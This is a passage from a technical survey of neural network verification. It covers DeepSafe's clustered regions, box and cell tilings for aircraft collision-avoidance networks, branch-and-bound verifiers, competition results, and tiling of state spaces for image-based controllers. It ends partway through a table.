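The actual share of the domain is unknown, because real clusters are not cubes and Gopinath and colleagues do not give their radii. The 18 safe clusters are 0.25% of all 7,246. They came from the 40 densest clusters, which DeepSafe selects because a constant label is most plausible there, so the success rate of 18 out of 40 may not hold for the rest. Trying all 7,100 clusters of two or more points with the same time limit could take up to 85,200 hours, or almost ten years on one machine.

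Better-shaped regions could remove some of the waste. Later work on collision avoidance used box-shaped clusters, which suit a verifier because a box needs only a lower and an upper bound on each input. The gaps at decision boundaries would remain, but they are partly deliberate. DeepSafe shrinks its regions because the true label is least certain at their edges.

### Why every digit cluster failed

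For MNIST, clustering and verification both used l1 distance, so this mismatch did not arise. (If it had, the l1 ball would have filled about 10^−1041 of the l2 ball.) Yet none of the ten clusters was safe. Reluplex checked each cluster for each of the nine wrong labels and found a counterexample in 88 of the 90 queries. In each of the two densest clusters, it found none for the label with the lowest score at the centroid. Gopinath and colleagues converted the counterexamples to images and checked them by eye. Their published examples are images of a 1 that the network classifies as an 8, a 4 and a 3.

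The failure could come from the dimension of the input, the way the network was trained or the limits of the verifier. The verifier's limits explain almost none of it. A counterexample is conclusive, so a faster verifier would have reached the same verdict on all ten clusters.

The verifier mattered much more for ACAS Xu, where 12 of the 40 clusters had at least one time-out. These networks are small, with 300 neurons in six layers according to Ladner and colleagues. Gopinath and colleagues give 300 per layer, apparently by mistake. The 2026 competition included 186 standard ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas the original runs of those queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. DeepSafe's queries are different, but a current verifier would probably settle many of the 12 unresolved clusters and could find counterexamples in some of them.

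MNIST's higher dimension affects the clustering before any verification starts. Single-point clusters make up 40% of the MNIST clusters, compared with 2% for ACAS Xu. A single-point cluster has an average radius of zero, so DeepSafe has no region to certify around that point. The MNIST clusters with more than one point hold about 13 images each, compared with about 375 points for ACAS Xu.

Clusters should be smaller when data vary in many directions. The ACAS Xu data contain enough points for a grid with 19 values along each of five axes. If digits vary in 13 directions, Pope and colleagues' highest estimate for MNIST, then 60,000 images are enough for only about 2.3 values along each. Neighbours are therefore farther apart relative to the spread of the whole data set, so a cluster is more likely to contain another label and need splitting. Dimension may not explain the whole difference,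 however, because MNIST also has twice as many labels and 44 times fewer data points, and the clustering used a different norm.

Gopinath and colleagues interpret a single-point cluster in a sparse area as a sign of too little training data. In a dense area, they think it suggests that irrelevant inputs are forcing repeated splits, and that it would be better to cluster the more abstract features computed inside the network. Other methods derive the regions directly from the neurons' activations.

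In high dimensions, the candidate balls also extend much further than the data in some directions. Suppose the images in a digit cluster have an average l1 distance of 20 from their centroid, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For real images, this distance usually comes from modest changes to many pixels, and averages only about 0.026 per pixel. But the l1 ball of radius 20 also contains images in which only 20 pixels have changed, each from black to white. The cluster contains no such images, and a solver can choose whichever 20 pixels fool the network most easily. In five dimensions, there are far fewer ways to concentrate the change.

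High dimension does not rule out certificates altogether. The CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% has 3,072 inputs, almost four times as many as a digit classifier, but its designers trained it to have certificates in l∞ balls of a small radius they chose. Gopinath and colleagues mention no such training for their digit network. They say the result is unsurprising because MNIST networks are known to be easy to fool.

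*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) gives further evidence that training affects how easily a network can be verified. It describes a method that encourages each neuron to stay either on or off throughout a small neighbourhood of an input. This leaves the verifier with fewer cases to split and gives it tighter bounds. In tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained this way stayed verifiable as the radius grew, while those trained by other methods did not.

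Ordinary training is thus a likely cause of most of the counterexamples, but the 2017 experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the regions' size and shape. A network trained to be robust in l∞ balls of radius 0.1 has no guarantee against an image with 20 pixels switched from black to white, so it might also fail on DeepSafe's clusters. Isolating the effect of training would require verifying the same ten regions on a network trained to be robust inside them.

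### Later uses of data-shaped regions

The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 competition combines data-shaped regions with training of this kind. One of its two networks recognises questions about whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's proposers take a sentence that should get a positive label, generate variants with the same meaning by altering characters, words or the whole sentence, and draw the smallest box containing all the variants. The verifier must prove that every point in the box gets the positive label.

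Ladner and colleagues report that the proposers used adversarial training inside these boxes, so each network was trained on the kind of region it was later tested on. The networks are small, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and each of the 1,080 queries has a 20-second limit. The true label is more likely to be constant across a box around variants of one sentence than across a k-means cluster, because the variants are designed to share a meaning. But this still assumes that the label stays the same at every point between the variants, and most of those points may not correspond to any sentence.

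Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, recommend a version of DeepSafe for safety-critical systems. They use Marabou, a newer verifier, and search for a radius at which the proof succeeds around each centroid instead of testing only the average radius r, so a cluster that fails at r can still yield a smaller tile. They suggest that a deployed system could check whether an incoming input lies in one of these tiles. They also apply targeted robustness to a network that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. A proof can show that the network never labels a fast driver as slow within the verified radius.

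DeepSafe expects the regions around centroids to be larger than those around individual inputs, because each centroid represents a cluster of many points. But clustering does not move the decision boundary, so a centroid's region can be larger only if the centroid is farther from the boundary than the data points are. This is plausible for a compact cluster, whose outer points lie nearer to other classes, but not for an elongated or curved one, whose centroid may even lie in another class.

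Clustering can also save time without changing what gets certified. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents BaVerLy, a verifier that takes a set of inputs and a fixed radius ε. It groups inputs that activate similar sets of neurons, verifies the ε-balls around them together in small batches, and learns during the run which batch size works best. The certificates cover these balls but not the space between them.

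*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* starts from the whole input region to which a safety property applies, rather than from data clusters, and aims to list every part of it where the property holds. Doing this exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Its method, ε-ProVe, therefore estimates the network's range of outputs from samples and returns a lower estimate of the safe area. ε-ProVe can find safe regions where there are no data points, but its guarantee is probabilistic, whereas each of DeepSafe's 18 safe regions has a proof.

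## Complete tilings in few dimensions

DeepSafe certified 18 small balls in a five-dimensional domain and left most of the rest unchecked. Boxes can cover an entire domain of five dimensions, and several groups have nearly done this for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. They had to deal with decision boundaries, which no single-label tile can cross. For networks that receive camera images, other researchers have tiled the few quantities that determine the image, such as the camera's position, instead of the pixels.

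### Boxes built from a lookup table

ACAS sXu is a collision-avoidance system for small drones. It looks up the best advisory for each encounter in a large table, which needs more memory than a small aircraft may have. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks to imitate the table of an early prototype. This cut the memory from about 2 GB to 792 kB, and the networks agree with the table in 94.4% of its 121 million states. Each network has five inputs: two coordinates for the other aircraft's position, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network the system uses.

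The table gives the right advisory at every point of a grid, so one could try to certify a ball around each point, large enough to reach the neighbouring points. Irfan and colleagues saw this as difficult because each network has more than 810,000 training points and certificates must fail for points near a decision boundary. They therefore grouped the points into boxes instead of the balls that DeepSafe had used.

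The grouping first collects adjacent points with the same advisory into clusters. A greedy procedure then divides each cluster into boxes. It takes one point at a time and tries to enlarge an existing box to include it without including any point from outside the cluster. If no existing box can be enlarged this way, the procedure creates a new box for the point. On average, this produces about 5,100 clusters and 76,000 boxes per network, or roughly one box for every ten points.

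Each box stops at its outermost points, which leaves a gap one grid step wide between neighbouring grid points with different advisories. The decision boundary should run through this gap. The method also leaves gaps between boxes with the same advisory. Irfan and colleagues suggest a second pass to fill these, but did not carry it out.

These gaps may be large. To have width along all five axes, a box must contain at least two grid values on each axis, and so at least 2^5 = 32 points. With 810,000 points and 76,000 boxes, the average is about 11 points per box. Even if a network's data included every combination of the five variables in the table, about 2.4 million points, the average would be only about 32. Many boxes therefore probably have no width along at least one axis. Irfan and colleagues do not report how much of the domain the boxes fill.

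The verifier Marabou then runs the same queries as in DeepSafe on each box, one for each wrong advisory. Whereas DeepSafe disqualified a whole cluster after one counterexample, this method cuts the box into four by bisecting its widest sides, and checks the pieces. It stops cutting when a piece spans 5% of the full range in every dimension, and counts that piece as not robust if it fails. The robust volume ratio is the share of the box's volume that passes. It is a lower bound, because a piece fails even if the counterexamples occupy only a tiny part of it.

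Irfan and colleagues tested a random sample of 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total, from 45 networks. The other five networks can be replaced by a constant, because their training data always give the same advisory. The median network was robust in 99.66% of the tested volume, and the mean was 97.68%. Four networks were below 95%, and the lowest was 67.03%.

Nearly all the boxes took less than 20 minutes each on four processor threads, with a mean of 14 seconds. At that rate, all 3.4 million boxes would take about a year and a half on one four-thread machine, or a few days on about a hundred. A complete run is therefore feasible, but it would prove nothing about the gaps, and every network in the sample had counterexamples.

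### A closed-loop proof in three variables

A wrong advisory may not lead to a collision, because the system issues a new one every second and can correct the error. Irfan and colleagues therefore also analysed the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's course and the new course changes the network's next input. The system is unsafe if the aircraft can be less than 500 feet apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation.

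This analysis divides the state space into cells that leave no gaps. For each cell, the verifier ReluVal finds every advisory that the network might give inside it. If a decision boundary crosses a cell, the cell has two or more possible advisories, and the analysis follows all of them. The tiling can be complete because the verifier proves a set of possible advisories for each cell instead of a single one.

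The equations of motion then give the cells the aircraft might reach within one second from a given cell under a given advisory. The analysis starts 100 seconds before loss of vertical separation, with every cell marked as reachable, and repeats this step until the countdown ends. It also keeps adding aircraft that appear at the maximum range. A cell counts as reachable if the computed region touches any part of it, so the result can include states that no real encounter would reach, but it never omits a reachable state. If no unsafe cell is marked as reachable, the system is therefore safe under the assumed motion.

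To limit the number of cells, Irfan and colleagues fixed the drone's speed at 186 feet per second and the other aircraft's at 142, which left three variables. Their analysis was inconclusive with a grid of 6.86 million cells. With a finer grid of 34.6 million cells (334 × 288 positions and 360 headings), they proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,000 feet apart. The verifier took about four hours per network on average, up from three for the coarser grid. For the original table, the same analysis could guarantee a separation of only 781 feet.

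The result assumes that the other aircraft flies straight and the drone turns at exactly the advised rate. If both turn rates can be off by up to 0.1° per second, the guaranteed distance falls to 819 feet. At 0.2° per second it falls to 475 feet and the proof fails, although this may be because the set of reachable cells is overestimated rather than because there is a real danger.

The lookup table has 6 values for the drone's speed and 12 for the other aircraft's. Repeating the proof for all 72 combinations would require 72 × 34.6 million cells, or about 2.5 billion. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of cells, each network would take 12 days, which is feasible.

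However, it would prove safety only at those 72 pairs of speeds. To cover the speeds in between, each cell must include a range of speeds. The table's values for the other aircraft's speed are on average 109 feet per second apart, so a cell of that width adds about 100 feet of uncertainty to that aircraft's position at every one-second step. The fine grid's position cells are about 220 feet long on average, and shorter near the drone. The added uncertainty could easily make the analysis inconclusive again, and dividing the speeds more finely would multiply the 2.5 billion further.

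A tiling can also be used to search systematically for faults. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) studied networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. For each advisory, they calculated the region where giving it could make a collision unavoidable even though another advisory would still be safe. Because the region's edges are curved, the researchers replaced them with straight lines just outside the region and cut the result into thin slices for the verifier. The 42,032 queries took 11 hours on nine threads, and 3,957 of them produced counterexamples. Some of these may lie outside the true region, in the strip between its edge and the straight lines, but so many failures show that the networks were far from safe in isolation.

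### Bisection inside a verifier

Modern verifiers use a procedure called branch and bound, so the user does not have to choose a grid in advance. The verifier first computes a bound for the entire region. If the bound is inconclusive, it cuts the region in two and repeats the procedure on each half. It therefore creates small boxes only where the bounds on larger ones are inconclusive.

A function with one input shows why smaller boxes help. Let

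w(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x) − 0.8

for x between 0 and 1. The first two terms always add up to 1, so w is 0.2 everywhere. A simple verifier that bounds each term separately doesn't detect this. On the whole interval, both terms can be as small as 0, so its lower bound is −0.8. On an interval of length h, its bound is 0.2 − h. Three rounds of bisection give eight intervals of length 1/8, each with a bound of 0.075, which proves that w is positive.

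With more inputs, suppose w is the average of these two-term sums over all the inputs, minus 0.8. The bound is then 0.2 minus the average side length of the box, so every box needs an average side length below 0.2. Bisection achieves this with 8,192 boxes for five inputs, but needs more than 10^566 boxes for 784 inputs.

Better verifiers avoid the problem in this example with linear bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the inputs. The x in the first term then cancels the −x in the second, and the bound is exactly 0.2 without any splitting. In a ReLU network, linear bounds lose precision only at neurons whose input can take either sign within the box, so the verifier can split on these neurons instead of on inputs. With u such neurons there are at most 2^u cases, whatever the input dimension.

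Whether it is better to split inputs or neurons depends on the network. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons but only five inputs, so five bisections halve a box in every direction, which may fix many neurons as active or inactive. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Halving the range of one changes very little, and halving all of them produces 2^3072 boxes. Splitting on one influential neuron instead adds a condition on many pixels together. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 verification competition, splits inputs for small networks and neurons for larger ones. CORA, which came fourth, can split both at once.

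Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give results for both kinds of problem. These are the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Region in each query | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | whole domain | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| cersyve | 2 to 6 | whole state space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
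| ACAS Xu | 5 | part of the state space | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | surroundings of one image | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | surroundings of one image | 137 | 38 | 25 |

The image queries are harder than average because the organisers of those benchmarks removed images that a fast method could verify. The more important difference is that one query can cover an entire domain with up to six inputs, whereas an image query covers a tiny neighbourhood. Two other tools, NeuralSAT and nnenum, also solved all the ACAS Xu queries.

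Input splitting still becomes slow within a few dimensions. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) reduces the computation by discarding parts of a box that a linear bound has already verified. Suppose the bound on the unit square is w(x) ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Only points with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 remain unverified, and neither of their coordinates can exceed 0.5, so the verifier can shrink the box to a quarter of its area before splitting it again.

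More generally, if the bound is w(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d + c and aᵢ is positive, the points in doubt satisfy

xᵢ ≤ (−c − the sum of the smallest values of aⱼxⱼ over all other j) / aᵢ.

If aᵢ is negative, the same expression gives a lower limit. Zhou and colleagues report up to 96% fewer subproblems. On a controller-stability benchmark, the number fell from about 142 million to 5.3 million.

Shrinking the box in this way works best in few dimensions. For example, if the points in doubt satisfy x₁ + … + x_d ≤ d/4, the box shrinks for d = 2 or 3. From d = 4 onwards, any single coordinate can reach 1 if the others are 0, so the box stays the same. A second version of the method uses the constraint to improve the bounds on individual neurons directly, so it doesn't depend on a smaller box.

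### Keeping the table where proofs fail

All these methods can end with regions where the network is wrong. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid design for the larger ACAS Xu system that uses the original table in those regions. Before deployment, a verifier checks the network box by box. In flight, a small program finds the box containing the current encounter. The advisory comes from the network if that box has a proof, and otherwise from the stored part of the table.

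The table's grid values define the boxes. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it is also given by the table somewhere in that box. If all the corners of a box have the same advisory, the network must give that advisory throughout the box; otherwise it may give any of the corners' advisories. A decision boundary can therefore run through a certified box, as in the closed-loop analysis.

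This makes the cover complete by design. If a box fails, the system uses the table there, which takes some memory but keeps the guarantee intact. The guarantee is that the system behaves like the table, which aviation authorities already accept as the reference.

Damour and colleagues ran the check with the two speeds fixed at 438 and 414 feet per second and the aircraft at the same altitude, which left three variables and 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a fast incomplete verifier, took about 15 minutes to check them, and two exact verifiers then spent 48 to 56 hours on the boxes it could not settle. Each failed box takes 24 bytes to record. For their own networks, the list of failed boxes takes up about 4 kB (around 170 boxes), compared with 974 kB (about 40,000 boxes) for an earlier set of networks.

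Including the speeds would multiply the number of boxes by 121, to about 36.8 million. At the same rate, the exact verifiers would need eight or nine months on the same hardware. Damour and colleagues keep the speeds fixed, arguing that the chosen values are the worst case most of the time and that decisions at lower speeds are similar. This is an assumption about the system, so the proof is complete only for the two fixed speeds.

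Pagetti (2023) reports in the project slides *ANITI DAYS 2023* that replacing the table with networks reduces memory use from 4 GB to 3 MB. A follow-up paper, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, sets out the argument that a manufacturer could present to regulators under a planned aviation standard for machine learning.

### Tiling the world instead of the pixels

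Even a small camera image has too many pixels for any of these grids. A 32 by 32 greyscale image has 1,024 values, and covering the unit cube with l∞ balls of radius 0.1 takes 5^1024 boxes, or about 10^716. But if the camera always looks at the same scene, only a few quantities determine the image. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) divide the range of these quantities into tiles, using an algorithm called Tiler.

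In Tiler, a state of the world is one possible situation. An observation process, such as a camera, turns each state into an image or a set of possible images. The feasible inputs are all the images this process can produce. The state also determines the correct answer, so Tiler can prove that the network's output is close to the truth, which a local certificate cannot do.

For a network that estimates a number, Tiler has five steps:

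1. Divide the state space into cells that together cover all of it.
2. For each cell, find an interval [l, u] that contains the correct answer for every state in the cell.
3. Compute a box of pixel values that contains every image the cell can produce.
4. Use a verifier to find an interval [p, q] that contains the network's output for every image in that box.
5. Compute the error bound for the cell, max(q − l, u − p).

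Suppose a cell contains offsets from 10.0 to 10.1, and the network's output for its box is always between 9.8 and 10.6. The error is then at most the larger of 10.6 − 10.0 and 10.1 − 9.8, which is 0.6. The largest such bound over all cells bounds the error for every feasible input.

Yang and Rinard state four conditions under which the bounds are sound:

- Every feasible image belongs to at least one cell's set of images.
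- Whenever y is a possible correct answer for an image x, some cell can produce x and has y in its interval [l, u].
- Each pixel box contains all the images of its cell.
- Each output interval [p, q] contains all the network's outputs on the corresponding box.

To prove the bound, let x be a feasible image and y any correct answer it might have. By the second condition, some cell produces x and has y between l and u. By the third, x lies in that cell's pixel box, and by the fourth, the network's output lies between p and q. The output therefore differs from y by at most max(q − l, u − p).

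The second condition allows for ambiguous images. If two distant states produce the same image, no network can give the right answer for both, so the error bound must be large. Decision boundaries cause no difficulty here, because the network's output is a number and the proof allows some error in it.

### The road and the camera

In Yang and Rinard's case study, a camera stands at a fixed height above a straight road. Its state has two variables, the sideways offset from the centre line and the viewing angle. The offset ranges from −40 to 40 units of about 5 centimetres each, and the angle from −60° to 60°. A small convolutional network estimates the offset and angle from a 32-by-32-pixel image.

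The scene is simple enough that the pixel boxes can be calculated by geometry. The upper half of the image is always sky, so its pixels are constant. Each pixel in the lower half shows one point of the road, which sweeps over a small area as the camera moves within a cell. The brightness of this point depends only on its distance from the centre line. That distance is smallest and largest at the corners of the cell, or at one particular angle along two of its edges, so checking these few cases gives the exact range of each pixel.

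Yang and Rinard used 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 cells, each measuring 0.1 units by 0.1°. For each cell, an exact solver found the smallest and largest values of each of the two outputs. These four problems per cell, 3.84 million in total, took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or roughly half a second of processor time each.

| | Offset (units) | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the range | 80 | 120° |
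| Proved limit on the error | 12.66 | 7.13° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 | 4.08° |

The worst offset error is therefore between 46 and 63 centimetres, so the bound is fairly tight. In 99% of the state space, Tiler guarantees an offset error below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres. The large bounds mostly occur where the network makes large errors.

The remaining slack has two sources. Even a perfect network would get an error bound equal to the width of the cell's interval, and a pixel box also contains combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces. Smaller cells reduce both, and they don't always increase the total solving time, which was lowest for cells of 0.2. With larger cells there are fewer problems, but each one is much slower to solve because more neurons can be either on or off.

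The 960,000 tiles cover every image that this camera can take, while the pixel cube would need 10^716. The number is smaller because it depends on the dimension of the state space, but it still grows exponentially with that dimension. If the camera's height and the brightness of daylight could also vary, with 100 steps for each, there would be 9.6 billion tiles. At the same speed, they would take nearly 700 years of processor time, or about 17 years on the 40 processors.

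Tiler proves that its list of tiles contains all the relevant inputs, which had not been done for natural images in general. The proof depends on an exact description of how the images arise, so the real road must look like the model, with a flat surface, clean lines, a black sky and no other cars. An image with a shadow across the road isn't a feasible input, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

The case study has no sensor noise, but the framework could allow for it, because the observation process may produce a set of images for each state. If every pixel may be wrong by up to ε, each pixel box has to be widened by ε on both sides. The number of tiles stays the same, but verification becomes harder and the error bounds grow.

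A deployed system would also need to know whether an incoming image is feasible. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide this, even for their simple road. The system can easily check whether the image lies in one of the pixel boxes. If it does, the network's output is in the interval for that box, so it is close to the network's output for some feasible image. An infeasible image has no defined correct answer, so the estimate for it cannot be judged correct or incorrect.

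### A generator in place of the camera

Most real scenes have no exact formula. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the formula with a second neural network. The controller steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway, using images from a camera on the wing. The images come from a flight simulator and have only 8 by 16 pixels after processing. Covering even this 128-dimensional cube would take about 10^89 boxes of radius 0.1.

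The second network is a generator that learns from examples to produce runway images. It has four inputs. Two describe the aircraft's state (its distance from the centre line and its heading error). The other two are latent variables, which have no fixed meaning but account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives one larger network that turns these four numbers into a steering command, so a verifier can treat the images as internal values.

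Katz, Corso and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. Their verifier couldn't handle the best generator's architecture, so they trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers to imitate it. They divided the range of each of the two state variables into 128 steps, which gives 16,384 cells. For each cell, a branch-and-bound search over all four inputs found the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could output, to within a small tolerance.

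The rest of the method resembles the closed-loop analysis for drones. The steering range and the equations of motion determine which cells the aircraft might reach next. The proof guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions with a moderate heading error. It is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards, because there may be no time to turn. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10°, the controller brings it close to the centre line within 16 seconds and keeps it there.

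The guarantee applies to the images the generator can produce, which differ from real ones. The generator also produced flawed images near the limits of the latent variables, so Katz, Corso and colleagues narrowed the range of both variables from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8]. This removes 36% of the latent square from the proof. They report that the change hardly affected how well the generator matched the training images.

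To measure this match, they used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning one white pixel black. For the chosen generator, the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. The measure also revealed that a generator trained differently left out large parts of the centre line. A proof based on that generator would have been equally valid mathematically but would have had little relevance to the runway.

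The proof covers a real image only if the generator can reproduce it exactly, so a small distance is not enough. Local robustness could close this gap. If every real image were within some distance η of a generated image for the same state, it would be enough to verify the controller for all generated images with any added noise of size up to η. Katz, Corso and colleagues leave adding noise to future work. Even then, the claim that every real image is within η of a generated one would be statistical, because nobody can check every image the camera might take.

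Later work uses the same combined network. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) describe generators as a current approach to verifying image-based controllers, and note that there is no established way yet to model the range of images a system may encounter. A benchmark in the 2025 competition, based on their work, tests whether the taxiing controller stays close to a simpler linear model in each region of its four inputs. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 queries and refuted the other.

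A related benchmark in the same competition uses a generator that draws the view from a car with another vehicle at a chosen distance ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the generated image, and the verifier must prove or refute that the estimate is close to the chosen distance. The combined network has five inputs, the distance and four latent variables, while the images have up to 64 by 64 pixels. Three tools solved all 21 queries, proving 9 and refuting 12. Each query covers only a small range of the inputs, so these results do not form a complete tiling.

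Another option is to measure the scene instead of learning to imitate it. The MetaRoom benchmark uses three-dimensional scans of rooms to calculate what a robot's camera would see as it moves or turns slightly. Each query gives the range of every pixel over one small movement, as Tiler does, and a tool must determine whether the network still recognises the same object. The winning tool solved 99 of 100 queries, but each covers a movement of only about a hundredth of a millimetre, or a turn of 0.00025°, in either direction. At that size, covering one metre of movement along a line would take 50,000 tiles, and covering a 10° turn as well would take a billion.

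## Tiles shaped by the network

The counts so far apply to balls and boxes, whose shapes don't depend on the classifier. But a tile can be any region on which one proof holds, and some classifiers need very few tiles if the tiles have the right shape.

### Two half-spaces

The earlier classifier labels a digit image "bright" or "dark" depending on whether its average pixel value reaches 0.5. Images with an average above 0.5 form one tile, and those below 0.5 form another. Each tile is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface, and the proof for each follows directly from the classifier's definition. These two tiles cover everything except the boundary in any number of dimensions.

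Covering the cube with certified balls takes far more pieces. An l∞ ball needs a radius of at least 0.5 to contain two corners of the cube, and changing every pixel by 0.5 is enough to change the label of the image at the centre. A certified ball therefore contains at most one corner. Even if the cover may leave out all images with an average pixel value between 0.49 and 0.51, more than half of the cube's 2^784 corners remain, so it still needs more than 10^235 balls.

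The half-spaces also work for robustness. An l∞ change of 0.1 moves the average by at most 0.1, so every image with an average of at least 0.6 or below 0.4 is 0.1-robust. These images still form only two tiles, but the tiles contain almost none of the cube's volume, because hardly any random static has an average that far from the boundary. A better shape therefore avoids the exponential count but still leaves a gap at the decision boundary.

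### Crossing from one linear region to the next

A deep ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each neuron is either on (its output is positive) or off (its output is zero). Once we fix the state of every neuron, the network computes a single linear function, and the inputs that produce those states form a polytope called a linear region. Inside a linear region the network is a linear classifier, so flat cuts divide the region into one tile per label. Doing this in every region would cover the whole domain except for ties between labels, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

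One way to limit the work is to visit only the regions near a given input. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) does this with an algorithm called GeoCert. It starts in the region containing the input x, sorts the region's flat sides by their distance from x, and takes the nearest. If the label changes at that side, the search ends, and the side's distance from x is the largest radius a certificate at x can have. Otherwise GeoCert crosses into the next region, adds that region's sides to the list, and again takes the nearest. The distance never decreases during the search, so stopping early still gives a valid certificate with a smaller radius.

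This works because linear regions meet side to side. When polytopes overlap arbitrarily, the boundary of their union can be complicated. Jordan and colleagues construct k flat slabs in n dimensions whose union has a boundary of at least order k^(n−1) pieces. The boundary of a union of linear regions has at most as many pieces as the regions have sides in total.

GeoCert was tested on small networks that tell the digit 1 from the digit 7. On a network with 70 neurons, it found an average l∞ radius of 0.191 over 128 images, compared with 0.136 from a fast incomplete method, and took an average of 1.3 seconds per search. On a network with three layers of 20 neurons, it did not finish within five minutes, but its partial results were better than the fast method's.

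GeoCert returns a ball around one input x, and Jordan and colleagues don't report how much of the domain such balls cover. A ball of radius 0.191 fills less than 10^−327 of the 784-dimensional cube's volume. The linear regions that GeoCert visits extend beyond this ball. The part of each region with the same label as x is also certified, but the algorithm doesn't return these parts as a tile.

### Moving the centre of the ball

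Choosing a better centre can also give a larger ball. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) finds the nearest input that violates the required property, then looks for other violations in opposite and perpendicular directions. It moves the centre to the average of these points and repeats until the radius settles. In the limit, the ball touches the boundary of the safe region in at least two places. A second version of the algorithm collects many balls, placing each new centre outside the existing ones.

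For a power-grid network with three inputs, the first version found radii three to nine times as large as those from two simpler methods, so the volumes were 27 to 729 times as large. The second version found mostly small balls, which lay near the boundary, as in a Whitney decomposition.

On MNIST, most of the radii were below 0.07. Covering the cube with l∞ balls of radius 0.07 takes 8^784 balls, or about 10^708. Choosing better centres lowers the base of this exponential, but the exponent is still 784. Chehade and colleagues aim to capture the whole safe region but do not report what share of it their balls cover in either problem.

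The MNIST balls also have a weaker guarantee. To save time, the researchers used a solver that is guaranteed to find the nearest violation only under a condition on the states of the neurons. If the condition fails, the solver may return a more distant violation, which would make the ball too large. In their tests, the solver's answers were within 0.004 of the exact ones.

### Patterns of active neurons

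A tile can be defined by the states of the network's neurons, in which case it need not be a ball. An activation pattern fixes some neurons as on and others as off, and leaves the rest free. A pattern with u free neurons can combine up to 2^u linear regions into one tile.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) showed how to find such patterns and prove that they guarantee a label. Its smallest example is a network with two inputs, whose first two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₁ + x₂). If the first neuron is on and the second is off, the later layers always choose label 1. These conditions describe an infinite wedge that fills a quarter of the plane, and one proof covers all of it. A pattern in the second layer adds a neighbouring wedge in which both of the first two neurons are on. The combined tile fills 44% of the plane.

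The example shows two kinds of tile. If a pattern fixes a neuron and also every neuron that feeds into it, the tile is a single convex polytope. If the pattern fixes only neurons in one later layer, the tile is a union of polytopes, which can be much larger.

To find a polytope, Gopinath and colleagues start with the complete pattern of one input. They remove neurons from the pattern, first layer by layer from the output end and then one at a time, using a verifier to check that the label is still guaranteed. For patterns in a single layer, they record the neurons' states on many inputs and train a decision tree to find combinations that predict the label. The verifier then checks each pattern. If it finds a counterexample, they add neurons to the pattern and try once more.

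In one ACAS Xu network, a pattern in the fifth layer contained 109,417 of the 384,221 available inputs, or 28%. The verifier rejected this pattern until added constraints brought the number of fixed neurons to 48 of the layer's 50, so the proven tile contains at most 28% of the inputs. The researchers also proved 3,600 separate polytopes within the original pattern. Together these contained only 5,532 of the inputs, about 1.5 each, so nearly all of the pattern's coverage came from joining polytopes.

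Such tiles can help cover a larger region completely. In one test, the verifier had to show that the network always advises "clear of conflict" over a wide range of distances, directions and speeds. A direct attempt timed out after 12 hours. Gopinath and colleagues instead spent an hour proving the property on polytopes taken from the pattern, and fitted boxes inside them. They then cut the rest of the region into pieces and verified these in parallel. The slowest piece took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

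Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, tried to capture each MNIST digit with a single pattern of on and off neurons. A neuron joins the pattern for the digit 1 if it is on for at least 99% of the training images of a 1, or off for at least 99% of them. They used the verifier Marabou to prove that a network with four layers of 256 neurons labels every image in the cube that follows this pattern as a 1. The tile contains 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. Certified balls around the training images contain none of these test images.

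The required level of agreement controls the size of the tile. A higher level admits fewer neurons to the pattern, which makes the tile larger:

| Agreement required | Test images inside their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) | Cases of a test image inside another digit's pattern |
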